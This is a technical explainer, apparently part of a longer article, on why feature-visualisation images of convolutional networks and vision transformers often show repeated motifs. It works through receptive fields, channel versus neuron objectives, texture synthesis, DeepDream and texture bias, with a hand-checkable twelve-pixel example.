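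Surprisingly, adding a unit near the bottom right in the experiment also changed rope-like shapes near the top left, which that unit would not have affected on its own. The article does not explain this, but overlapping receptive fields are a likely cause. The channel, number 654 in its block, has a full receptive field 191 pixels wide on a canvas 299 pixels wide. A new unit changes pixels it shares with many others, which changes the gradients of those units, and the effect spreads across the canvas. Each picture also comes from a fresh run, so a small difference in the early steps can lead the optimisation to a different local maximum.

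For channel 415 in the same block, a single unit changed a much broader area. The article suggests that the parallel paths through the block cause this difference, which is consistent with the calculated receptive field. Channel 415 belongs to a path with filters 7 wide, which gives it a full receptive field of 351 pixels.

### A worked example with twelve pixels

A one-dimensional example is small enough to check by hand and shows what happens when copies overlap. The canvas is a row of 12 pixels with values between −1 and 1. The filter is (−1, 2, −1), and the network replaces negative results with zero. The filter fits at 10 positions, centred on pixels 2 to 11, and its response at pixel $i$ is

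$$f_i = \max(0,\; 2x_i - x_{i-1} - x_{i+1}).$$

The largest possible response is 4, and only the pattern (−1, 1, −1), a bright pixel between two dark ones, produces it. Optimising the neuron objective gives this pattern and leaves the other nine pixels unchanged.

The channel objective gives a different result. The table compares four canvases. The last two columns show the average without the zeroing step and the average with each response squared after zeroing.

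| Canvas | Average response | Without zeroing | Average of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy: 0 0 0 0 −1 1 −1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Four copies: −1 1 −1 −1 1 −1 −1 1 −1 −1 1 −1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| Alternating: −1 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 1 −1 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Alternating at 30% contrast | 0.6 | 0 | 0.72 |

The single copy gives a response of 4 at its centre and 1 at each position two pixels away, for a total of 6. Four copies side by side give four responses of 4. The alternating signal has a bright pixel at five of the ten positions and gives five responses of 4.

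No canvas can score above 2.0. Before zeroing, the responses at two neighbouring positions $i$ and $i+1$ add up to $x_i + x_{i+1} - x_{i-1} - x_{i+2}$, which is at most 4. Each response alone is also at most 4, so their sum is still at most 4 after zeroing. The ten positions form five such pairs, which limits the total to 20. The only other canvases that reach this total alternate everywhere except in one place.

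The best canvas therefore repeats every 2 pixels, although the filter is 3 wide. Neighbouring copies share their dark pixels, so more copies fit than if they lay side by side. This could explain some of the small motifs in deep layers, because the motif in a channel picture can be smaller than the receptive field even if the pattern that most activates a single unit fills the field. How much copies can overlap in a real network depends on the pattern. Patches of fur or feathers can presumably share pixels with little loss of activation, while two whole birds can't.

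The example also shows how repetition spreads. Suppose gradient ascent starts from the canvas with one copy, centred on pixel 6. The responses at pixels 4 and 8 are already 1, because each has a dark pixel on one side. The next step brightens pixels 4 and 8 and darkens pixels 3 and 9. That gives pixels 2 and 10 a positive response, and they brighten in the following step. The ascent ends with an alternating signal on every pixel except the last, which no active position affects. The average is then 2.0.

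Gradient ascent can also stop early. On the canvas with four copies side by side, every pixel is already at its limit, and the gradient would only push it past that limit. No small change raises the average, so an ascent that reaches this canvas stays at 1.6. The starting noise determines where the copies first form, and therefore whether they end up two or three pixels apart. The spacing in a real picture can be irregular for the same reason.

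All this depends on the zeroing step. Without it, the alternating signal gives five responses of 4 and five of −4, which cancel. Pixels 3 to 10 each enter three responses, with weights −1, 2 and −1. These weights add up to zero, so those eight pixels can have any values without changing the average. The average depends only on the two pixels at each end and can't exceed 0.4. Zeroing removes the negative responses at the dark pixels, so they no longer cancel the positive responses at the bright ones. Programs often take the output of a deep layer before its own zeroing step and still get tiled pictures, because the layers below have already zeroed their negative results.

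### What the channel objective shares with texture synthesis

Averages over positions are also the basis of a method for generating new samples of a texture from a photograph of it. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from white noise and changed the pixels until the new image had the same statistics in VGG-19 as the original. For each layer they computed a table called the Gram matrix,

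$$G_{ij} = \sum_{k} F_{ik}\,F_{jk},$$

where $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$. An entry is large when filters $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. Because the sum runs over the whole grid, the matrix records which responses occur together but not where.

The researchers also tried the method on an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The new image preserved small regions of the photograph but not their overall arrangement. The preserved regions were larger when the researchers matched deeper layers, which they attribute to the larger receptive fields there.

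They also tested a much simpler version, closer to the channel objective, which matched only the average of each channel in five layers instead of Gram matrices. These 1,024 numbers were enough to produce recognisable textures. De Bortoli, Desolneux and colleagues (2019), in *Macrocanonical Models for Texture Synthesis*, built a texture model from about 2,000 such averages. Its results were comparable to those of other methods, but it lost some of the geometry in regular textures, which Gram matrices preserve. Averages are enough for many textures, and products of responses add some local structure.

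Suppose a program has to match an average response of 0.6 on the twelve-pixel canvas. One full-strength copy and an alternating signal at 30% contrast both do this. Also matching the average of squares, which corresponds to the diagonal of a Gram matrix, separates them, since it is 1.8 for the single copy and 0.72 for the alternating signal. But the single copy gives the same two averages at any of six places on the canvas. An objective made only of such averages therefore has no term that favours one object in one particular place.

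Lu, Zhu and Wu (2015), in *Learning FRAME Models Using CNN Filters*, provide good evidence that the averaging, and not the filters, is what loses the arrangement. They built two kinds of image model on the same VGG filters. Each model scores an image by a weighted sum of filter responses, and images with higher scores are more probable:

$$\text{texture model: } \sum_{k}\sum_{p} w_k\,F_{kp} \qquad\qquad \text{object model: } \sum_{k}\sum_{p} w_{kp}\,F_{kp}$$

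Filter $k$ has one weight for all positions in the texture model and a separate weight at each position $p$ in the object model. With filters from VGG's third convolutional layer and around ten aligned photographs per category, the object model generated objects, while the texture model generated textures. Lu and colleagues explain that averaging over space allows local patterns to be shuffled.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models learned from different kinds of image and the aligned photographs supplied the layout of the objects. But it shows that filters from a middle layer can represent a whole object if the objective specifies where each part belongs. The object model is equivalent to one unit in the next layer up, which has a separate weight for each filter at each position in the layer below. A neuron objective can therefore favour a particular arrangement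 of parts within the unit's receptive field.

Averages can retain a little information about position near the border. One of Gatys and colleagues' source images had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box appeared in the same corner of the generated textures. They found that some channels from conv3_1 onwards respond strongly only along the edges of the image, possibly because VGG adds zeros there. The average over such a channel therefore mostly reflects activations near the border.

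Discarding position is still standard in work on textures. *GramStatTexNet* (2026) computes Gram matrices from a bank of filters at several scales and orientations. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) uses Gram matrices from trained networks and notes that the generated images lose spatial structure but keep the visible properties of the texture.

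*Feature Visualization* uses Gram matrices to make several pictures of the same channel differ from one another. The optimisation maximises the channel's activation while reducing the similarity between the pictures' matrices. Because the matrices don't record where features appear, this favours pictures with different parts or surfaces. Two pictures with the same parts in different layouts could still have very similar matrices.

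The comparison with texture synthesis is limited because activation maximisation has no target value to match. Gatys and colleagues matched up to about 852,000 numbers to their values in a real photograph, whereas activation maximisation raises one number as far as possible without constraining the others. For a filter that responds to leaves, a matching program stops adding leaves once the filter's average equals the photograph's, but a maximising program adds as many as will fit, at the highest contrast the image prior allows. A channel picture can therefore be denser and more regular than any texture the filter responds to in photographs, and its colours may be less natural.

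### What squaring a whole layer does in DeepDream

DeepDream, the whole-layer method that Mordvintsev and colleagues introduced, also sums responses over all positions, but it includes every channel and squares each response. Squaring gives more active units more influence on the pixels, because $\nabla(a^2) = 2a\,\nabla a$ for a unit with activation $a$. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a copy of Google's notebook, implements this in one line that sets the gradient at the target layer equal to the activations.

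This makes channels compete at each place on the canvas. The pattern with the strongest initial response grows fastest, and its lead increases with every step, so the starting photograph influences which patterns appear where. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appeared among leaves. A channel objective would instead produce one filter's pattern over the whole canvas.

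The images also depend on the training data. Evans (2019), in *Sensory Optimization*, notes that networks trained on ImageNet, which has 120 dog breeds among its classes, mostly produce dogs, while a network trained on photographs of places produces arches and windows. Squaring allows more variety but doesn't prevent repetition, because the objective is still a sum over positions and a second dog's head raises it just as the first did.

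Squaring also favours a few strong responses over many moderate ones. In the twelve-pixel example, the pattern (−1, 1, 1, −1) gives two responses of 2, while (−1, 1, −1) gives one of 4. The responses sum to 4 in both cases, but their squares sum to 8 in the first and 16 in the second, so the squared objective is higher for the single sharp peak.

Some programs called DeepDream don't square the activations. The code in TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial takes the mean of all activations in each of two InceptionV3 layers and adds the two means. When explaining a particular DeepDream picture, it helps to know which version produced it.

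Within a single channel, the weighting of positions may matter less. *Feature Visualization I* tried three ways of raising a channel's activations towards a target value of 200. The first added up the shortfalls at all positions, which is equivalent to the channel objective. The second used the square root of the sum of squared shortfalls, which gives more weight to positions with weak responses, the opposite of DeepDream. The three methods produced much the same patterns for four channels.

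This is weak evidence, because if all the activations stay far below 200, the shortfalls are nearly equal and so are the weights. The remaining version was a stricter test. As coded, it at each step raises only the grid row with the lowest total, yet it also gave the same kind of pattern.

The Google notebook also lets the user influence which patterns appear by supplying a second photograph as a guide. For each position on the canvas, the program finds the position in the guide whose activations match best and adjusts the canvas towards those activations. The match can come from anywhere in the guide, so this option, like the Gram matrix, transfers the parts of a photograph without their arrangement. A flower from the guide's top left corner may appear at the bottom right of the canvas, or in several places.

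*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) distinguishes activation maximisation from caricaturisation, a technique similar to DeepDream that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in an existing image. A DeepDream picture made from a photograph depends on both the photograph and the network, so its repeated eyes or towers are poor evidence of what most strongly activates any one filter.

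### Comparing neuron and channel pictures of the same filter

The appendix to *Feature Visualization* recommends trying the neuron objective from block 4c onwards, where the channels are complex enough that it "can often help". A unit in block 4c has a full receptive field wider than a training photograph, so it can in principle respond to a whole object and its surroundings. The neuron objective also leaves out the channel's other positions, which would compete for the same pixels. The appendix doesn't report how often the neuron objective helps.

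Readers can compare the two without running any code in Youngjin Shin's interactive playground, also called *Feature Visualization*, which covers more than 1,500 units of GoogLeNet and has both channel and single-unit pictures. In the InceptionV3 experiment with growing numbers of positions, maximising one unit produced a local patch, while maximising the whole channel produced a pattern across the canvas, as the derivation predicts.

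For someone who already has a tiled channel picture, a neuron picture of the same filter is the most direct test of whether averaging caused the tiling. The two runs should use the same canvas size, starting noise and image prior. Three other details affect the comparison:

- The channel objective divides by the number of positions, so each unit's gradient is far smaller than under the neuron objective. Dividing the gradient by its mean absolute value before each step, as the Google notebook does, makes the step sizes comparable.
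- The unit should be near the centre of the grid, which is Lucent's default. A unit near the edge has padding in part of its field and may produce only part of its pattern.
- The motif should be measured inside the unit's field. Anything outside it comes from the starting noise or the image prior.

If the neuron picture shows one large object and the channel picture shows many copies of it, or of one of its parts, the repetition probably comes from averaging over positions. The neuron picture is then better evidence of what a single unit responds to. If the neuron picture shows one small motif about the same size as those in the channel picture, averaging explains why there are many copies but not why they are small. The unit may respond most strongly to a small pattern, or the optimisation may have stopped before a larger one formed.

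An image optimised for a single neuron can also contain several copies of a motif within that neuron's receptive field. Averaging over the channel's positions can't have caused those copies, because the objective included only one position.

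## Explaining repetition when a unit sees the whole image

If a single neuron's receptive field covers the canvas and its picture still contains copies of a motif, neither averaging over a channel nor a small receptive field can explain them. The same is true of class logits in AlexNet and VGG. Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, raise part of the same problem. The table shows which of these two explanations could apply to each target on a 224-pixel canvas.

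| Target | Small receptive field | Average over positions |
|---|---|---|
| Class logit in AlexNet or VGG | No | No |
| Central neuron in the last layer of ResNet-50 | No | No |
| Class logit in GoogLeNet, ResNet or MobileNet | No | Yes, just before the output |
| Channel in a vision transformer | No | Yes, in the usual objective |

### How each gradient step adds fragments

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't depend on a small receptive field or an average. When a program changes an image to raise the ostrich logit, each step intensifies the ostriches already there and also draws new fragments of ostrich, such as extra heads, in other places. Both changes raise the logit, and the gradient combines them in a single set of pixel changes, so the program can't make one without the other. The new fragments then grow in later steps.

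Their network was a variant of AlexNet with three fully connected layers at the end, so its logits are not averages over positions. Averaging at the output therefore can't be the only cause of repeated fragments.

A simplified formula shows why a second head raises the score. Let $c_p$ be the contrast of an ostrich head at place $p$ on the canvas, and $w_p$ the amount by which a head there raises the logit per unit of contrast. If the contributions simply add up, then

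$$s \approx \sum_p w_p\,c_p, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial c_p} = w_p .$$

The gradient pushes towards a head wherever $w_p$ is positive, even if the canvas already has one. For the score to be highest with exactly one head, it would need another term that lowers it when heads appear in two places. Training does little to produce such a term. A photograph of two ostriches has the same label as a photograph of one, and no training photograph shows ten heads without bodies, so training never corrects the network for responding strongly to such a picture. Nguyen and colleagues found photographs of both single bell peppers and groups of them in the same ImageNet class, so a logit that doesn't depend on the number of objects suits the task.

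The image prior can add to the effect. Suppose every $w_p$ is 1 and the program subtracts a penalty of $\lambda\sum_p c_p^2$ for strong contrast. One head with a contrast of 12 gives a score of 12 and a penalty of $144\lambda$. Four heads with a contrast of 3 each give the same score with a penalty of $36\lambda$. Erhan and colleagues hold the overall size of the pixel values fixed, which has a similar effect because $n$ equal heads then give a score proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. A real logit isn't linear in contrast, so these numbers are only illustrative.

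Some of Nguyen and colleagues' runs fit their account. Two runs that started from photographs of ostriches each ended with more than one ostrich. When they maximised the logit for fishing reels, starting from a photograph of a fish on grass, the program added more fish instead of reels. Fish often appear beside reels in the training photographs, so the program seems to copy whatever raises the logit, including the object's usual surroundings. These are only a few examples, and a direct test would be to paste a second head into a picture and check whether the logit rises.

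They also observed, as Yosinski and colleagues had before them, that maximising a neuron in AlexNet's convolutional layers often produces a single centred object, while maximising one in the fully connected layers more often produces several. For a single neuron, a wider receptive field leaves more room for copies, whereas under the small-patch explanation there should be fewer copies as the field grows.

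### Tolerance to where a part lies

The sum above assumes that a head counts as evidence in many places. Pooling is one reason it does, because keeping only the largest number in a block discards its position there. Suppose a filter responds to eyes, and four neighbouring units in its channel give 0, 8, 0, 0. Pooling in blocks of two gives 8, 0. If the eye moves one place left, the units give 8, 0, 0, 0, and the pooled result is still 8, 0. Later pooling layers remove the effect of larger movements. In VGG-16, neighbouring units just before the last pooling layer are 16 pixels apart, so a part can move 16 pixels within a block without changing the result.

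Adding a second eye in the same block (8, 8, 0, 0) also leaves the pooled result unchanged. Adding it in the other block (0, 8, 0, 8) changes the pooled result to (8, 8), so a later unit that gives both blocks a weight of 1 receives 16 instead of 8. The extra eye therefore either has no effect or raises the activation, unless the later unit has a negative weight for eyes at that place.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found signs of this tolerance in class-logit pictures from AlexNet and two VGG networks. The pictures contained easily recognisable object parts but were "fragmented and scrambled". Mahendran and Vedaldi took this to mean that the logits are highly tolerant of changes in pose and of hidden parts.

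Mahendran and Vedaldi also obtained copies without maximising anything, by changing an image until its activations in a chosen layer matched those of a photograph. When they matched the second fully connected layer of VGG-16, photographs of a spoonbill and a monkey gave pictures with several copies of the animal or its parts, at different positions and sizes. When they matched a late convolutional layer, only the spoonbill's pose changed, and only slightly. Raising activations above the target doesn't improve the match, so maximisation can't explain the extra copies. They appeared because the deep layer's activations hardly distinguish one animal from several. The match was loose, however, because the image prior was given much more weight for deep layers than for early ones.

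This tolerance has limits. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the positions within each channel before the last 30% of VGG-16's convolutional layers. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Positions rearranged in training | Positions rearranged in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 74.10% |
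| Yes | Yes | 74.07% |
| No | Yes | 23.49% |

The task hardly requires these layers to use the arrangement of parts, because a network that never had access to it did equally well. But the ordinary network lost most of its accuracy without the arrangement, so it had learned to use it. On ImageNet, the researchers could rearrange only the last few layers without much loss. For example, changing the last 6% of ResNet-50's layers reduced its accuracy from 75.47% to 74.68%.

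The fall to 23.49% probably exaggerates how much the arrangement of parts matters. Fan and colleagues rearranged each channel independently, which separated different channels' responses to the same eye and so broke up the parts as well as their arrangement. Earlier, *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) moved whole columns of the grid, which keeps all channels' responses at one position together. Classification performance fell a lot when this was done at the first convolutional layer, and gradually less at higher layers. By this measure, the position of parts matters less with depth, which is consistent with pictures that have recognisable parts in loose arrangements.

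### Units that respond to a texture at any offset

A single unit can also respond to a repeating pattern regardless of its phase, meaning where the pattern's light and dark areas fall. Complex cells in the visual cortex of mammals do this. In a standard model, a complex cell adds up the responses of simple cells that respond most to stripes of the same width and direction but at different phases. Ordinary activation maximisation gives the same striped patch for a complex cell as for a simple cell, because it finds only one of the many phases that activate the complex cell.

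In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues looked for such units in VGG-19. For each unit, they optimised several images at once, making them as different from one another as possible while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum. One unit in layer conv3_1 responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, whatever the position and orientation of the grid lines. Another needed a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field. Units in a network with random weights were much less tolerant of every kind of variation, so VGG-19 acquired this tolerance in training.

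To measure tolerance to shifts, the researchers optimised a picture twice as wide as the unit's field so that every crop would excite the unit. They divided the average activation over these crops by the average activation for the unit's preferred images. The ratio is close to 1 for a texture unit, which keeps a high activation for all crops, and much lower for a unit that needs a shape in a particular place.

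Many units in VGG-19 had high ratios, and a neuron picture with a repeated motif accurately shows what excites them. The early layers of ResNet-50 had almost no such units, although both networks learned the same ImageNet task. Cadena and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why VGG works better than residual networks for texture synthesis.

These results concern low to intermediate layers, which in VGG-19 were conv1_2 to conv3_4. The receptive field in those layers is at most 48 pixels wide, so none of the units depended on a whole photograph. Units in the higher of these layers were also less tolerant of shifts. It would be risky to assume that a neuron at the end of VGG-19 behaves like the grid unit, and riskier still for ResNet-50.

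We can't tell from a channel picture whether a unit has this tolerance, because the channel objective rewards the pattern at every position. When Cadena and colleagues optimised a picture over all crops for one of the shape units, it looked like a field of slanted edges, but maximising the unit alone gave a circular pattern in one corner with rays leading away from it.

### Class logits that average over the grid

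In GoogLeNet, ResNet and MobileNet, the averaging of channels before the final layer, known as global average pooling, makes each class logit a weighted sum of the averages. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) uses this fact to map which parts of a photograph support a class. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the output of channel $k$ at one position, $w_k^c$ the weight of that channel for class $c$, and $P$ the number of positions. Leaving out a constant, the logit is

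$$s_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map, which gives the evidence for the class at each position. It has the same form as a channel whose filter is one position wide. Maximising the logit is therefore the same as maximising a channel's average, so the earlier argument about copies applies. With global max pooling, which keeps only each channel's largest value, a second identical bird's head would not change the logit.

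The average also gives the centre of the picture no advantage over the edges. In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) maximised the score for Border terriers in a ResNet-50 trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input. When the program could change the whole canvas from the start, most recognisable content ended up near the edges. They attribute this to the network's tolerance of shifts.

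However, the evidence at one position isn't always local. In ResNet-50 the full receptive field is wider than the photograph, so $M_c$ at one position can depend on what is elsewhere, and a second bird could in principle lower it. The amount of repetition therefore depends on what the network has learned. Zhu and Cangelosi compared pictures made by maximising class logits in MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, which all use global average pooling. They attributed MobileNet's clusters of insects to a reliance on local features, and described the InceptionV3 pictures as more spatially coherent and the ResNet50V2 pictures as sharply divided into separate forms. They judged only a handful of classes by eye, but the differences suggest that global averaging alone doesn't determine how repetitive a picture will be.

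### Collages from units with several preferred stimuli

Like the GoogLeNet channel for cats, foxes and cars, a class logit may have to respond to images that look nothing alike. Nguyen and colleagues note that the grocery store class includes rows of fruit and vegetables as well as shopfronts seen from a car park. They call these kinds of image the facets of a neuron. When a run starts from noise, nothing specifies which facet to draw, so different areas of the canvas may develop towards different facets. A bell pepper picture can then combine pieces of red and green peppers that would never belong to the same object.

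Starting the optimisation from an average of similar photographs, which favours one facet, produced more coherent pictures. Some repeated fragments remained, so a mixture of facets is only part of the cause.

Neurons in the hidden fully connected layers gave stranger combinations. The picture for one neuron looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The photographs that most activated that neuron included turtles and divers, but also sharks and whales, and a wider selection included bells, human faces and trucks. Starting the optimisation from an average of faces or of cars still produced something like a turtle with goggles.

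A collage is consistent with a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, but doesn't prove that it does. Nguyen and colleagues also considered that the neuron might respond to anything underwater, to a circular outline like that of goggles, or only as one part of a code spread over many neurons. They tried two methods for tracing an activation back to the pixels responsible for it, but neither showed which explanation was right.

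### What vision transformers show at different depths

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers, 768 in the common ViT-B design. Each layer first applies attention, which updates every patch's list with a weighted mixture of information from all patches. A feed-forward step then processes each patch separately, using the same weights. One entry in the list, taken across all patches, therefore corresponds to a channel in a convolutional network.

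Vision transformers produce repeated textures even though their full receptive fields always cover the whole image, so small fields aren't necessary for repetition. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found the same progression as in convolutional networks, from edges and textures in early layers to parts and then whole objects in deep ones. In the first five layers of a ViT-B model, Zhu and Cangelosi found periodic dots, lines and stripes in layers 1 and 2, more structured groupings in layers 3 and 4, and complex patterns organised across the whole picture in layer 5. The model's class logits gave diffuse pictures without clear boundaries, so access to the whole image doesn't guarantee a clear single object.

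These pictures don't isolate the effect of the wide field, because their objectives also reward copies, just as the channel objective does. Ghiasi and colleagues maximised the sum of an entry over all patches, and Zhu and Cangelosi also combined all patches. Comparing these pictures with ones that maximise the entry for a single patch would separate the effect of the wide field from that of the objective.

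The units may also use much less of the image than they could. Ghiasi and colleagues describe a feature in layer 5 whose optimised picture looks like gravel. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, it was active for the gravel patches but not for the lizard patches. The network had learned local responses although nothing in its design required them. The small-patch explanation could therefore still hold for early transformer layers if it is applied to the effective field instead of the full one.

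That explanation can't hold for the last layer, where the patches stop being local. Ghiasi and colleagues took the final classifier, which is normally applied to an extra vector representing the whole image, and applied it to individual patches without retraining. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs averaged 75.75%, compared with 84.20% normally, so almost any patch contains enough information to classify the whole picture. They conclude that the last layer has learned to do something like global average pooling. If so, transformer class logits may tolerate extra copies for the same reason that ResNet's do.

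A transformer that reuses one layer shows more clearly that how much of the image a unit sees isn't what separates textures from structured patterns. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-B that applies the same block twelve times instead of using twelve different blocks. It reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.9% for the ordinary version. Because every step uses the same weights, they could maximise the same neuron after different numbers of steps. Early steps gave mostly simple, periodic patterns, and later steps gave more structured ones.

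The neuron's weights and full field were the same for all of these pictures, and only the amount of processing before the neuron differed. However, the patches may have drawn on one another to different degrees at different steps, so the effective field could still have changed. The published examples cover only three neurons, and the researchers compared them by eye.

Training makes a difference even in late layers. Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, applied Ghiasi and colleagues' method to randomly chosen neurons in five models based on ViT-B. Early layers gave simple patterns in all five. In later layers, the results depended on how each model had learned:

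| Model | Training task | Pictures from late neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | Labelling photographs | Specific textures |
| MAE | Filling in missing patches | Specific textures |
| SAM | Outlining regions | Specific textures |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | Patterns of recognisable things |
| DINOv2 | Learning from images without labels | Complex abstract shapes |

The models had the same basic design and were visualised with the same method, so differences in receptive field are unlikely to explain the contrast. The descriptions summarise a small sample of pictures. The models also differ in both training data and task, so one can't tell which matters more.

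The choice of target within a transformer also affects the pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues got poor results from the 768-number lists that attention works with, and much clearer ones from the middle of the feed-forward step, where each patch has 3,072 numbers. They suggest that the shorter lists must represent many concepts with few entries, so each entry responds to several. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is consistent with this, since people who examined three transformers found sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret than raw neurons throughout the layers. That study used photographs, so it doesn't establish that optimised pictures of such features would contain fewer collages.

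Sometimes the unit detects repetition itself. Maximising one feature in a CLIP model produced a picture of a crowd, and the photographs that activated the feature most showed many copies of an object, though the type of object varied. Ghiasi and colleagues think the feature may correspond to words in captions that describe a multitude.

A small receptive field is enough to produce repetition when a program maximises a channel on a large canvas, but repetition can also occur without one. A calculated receptive field wider than the canvas rules out this explanation, the simplest one for a tiled picture, but it is no reason to expect a single object.

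## Checking whether the network relies on texture or shape

The repeated textures could also accurately reflect what the network has learned. Nguyen and colleagues raised the possibility that a classifier might recognise bell peppers only by their shiny skin. If so, maximising the activation would be unlikely to produce a whole pepper. This tendency to rely on surface pattern more than outline is called texture bias, and researchers disagree about how strong it is in networks trained on ImageNet.

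### Images whose outline and surface disagree

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures in which outline and surface belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which changes a photograph until its Gram matrices match those of another image, while keeping the photograph's layout. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures in 16 everyday categories from 160 photographs of objects and 48 texture images. They used only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly, so a network that missed the cat in the combined picture had recognised it in the original.

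The researchers then counted how many answers matched the outline and how many matched the surface. The percentages leave out answers that matched neither.

| Observer | Answers matching the outline | Answers matching the surface |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The training images seem to cause much of this bias. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this set, Stylized-ImageNet, classified by shape in 81% of cases, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs.

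They define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so one bottle is not a texture but a picture packed with bottles is. Some of their texture images were packed with objects in this way. By this definition, a tiled picture is a texture whether it repeats a patch of fur or a complete dog's head.

If texture bias caused the tiling, networks with a stronger texture bias should produce more of it, but the class pictures described earlier don't follow that pattern. AlexNet has the weakest texture bias of the four networks, yet a variant of it produced the repeated ostrich heads. ResNet-50 is almost as biased as VGG-16, but its close relative ResNet50V2 gave pictures with clearly separate forms. This is weak evidence, because the pictures were made with different optimisation methods. A cleaner test would run the same optimisation on two copies of ResNet-50, one trained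 on ImageNet and one on Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues have published the weights.

### Classifying from small patches

A network can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. This limits the receptive fields in the last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. Like other networks with global average pooling, a BagNet averages the evidence for each class over all positions. Because the evidence at each position comes from only one small patch, the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the classification.

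Geirhos and colleagues compared BagNets with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the right class has one of the network's five highest scores. In each column, the training and test images come from the same dataset.

| Network | Widest patch it can use | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |
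| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Whole image | 92.9% | 79.0% |

A patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2% of a photograph, and scoring such patches separately is enough to classify most ImageNet images. Training on ImageNet therefore does little to make a network learn whole shapes. On Stylized-ImageNet, where small patches contain little useful information, networks limited to them fall much further behind networks that see the whole image.

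Maximising a BagNet's class logit should produce a tiled picture, because every patch that resembles a wheel raises the bicycle score, and a 224-pixel canvas has room for 36 non-overlapping patches of 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge point out that such a model would give five unconnected wheels a higher bicycle score than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

Some ordinary networks resemble BagNets more closely than others. Brendel and Bethge covered separate patches of a photograph with their average colour, one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects on the logit add up exactly to the combined effect if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the effects nearly added up for patches more than 30 pixels apart, which supports the earlier assumption that two ostrich heads contribute separately to the score. In deeper networks such as ResNet-152, distant parts of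 the image interacted more strongly.

Brendel and Bethge also tested VGG-16 on photographs scrambled by Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis. Accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. The test favours VGG-16 because the synthesis matches statistics of a network's own activations. This kind of synthesis also fails with ResNets, for reasons that Brendel and Bethge say are not fully understood, so the test can't be repeated on every network design.

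### Scrambling features inside a network

Cutting up a photograph damages the parts as well as their arrangement. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck, 2022) avoids this by rearranging the features inside the network. Farahat and colleagues trained base networks with receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 and 227 pixels. (They call these "effective" receptive fields, but the sizes are those of the full field.) They then froze each base network and trained a second network on its output. This second network could combine features from the whole image.

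The researchers compared three versions of the follow-up network. One received the features in their proper places, and another received them in a fixed scrambled order. The third used only filters of width 1, so it added layers without combining neighbouring positions.

On Sketchy, a set of 75,471 line drawings with no surface detail, the follow-up network greatly improved accuracy when features were in their proper places and the base network had a small receptive field. The improvement was smaller with scrambled features and slight with filters of width 1. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to combine distant parts when the task requires it. On ImageNet and on Animals, a set of photographs in 50 classes, correctly placed features gave only a small improvement, and scrambled features gave none.

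In another test, the researchers trained the follow-up network on correctly placed features and scrambled them only after training. This did the most damage on Sketchy, less on ImageNet and least on Animals. Swapping features only between neighbouring positions did much less damage, so most of the damage came from losing the larger arrangement.

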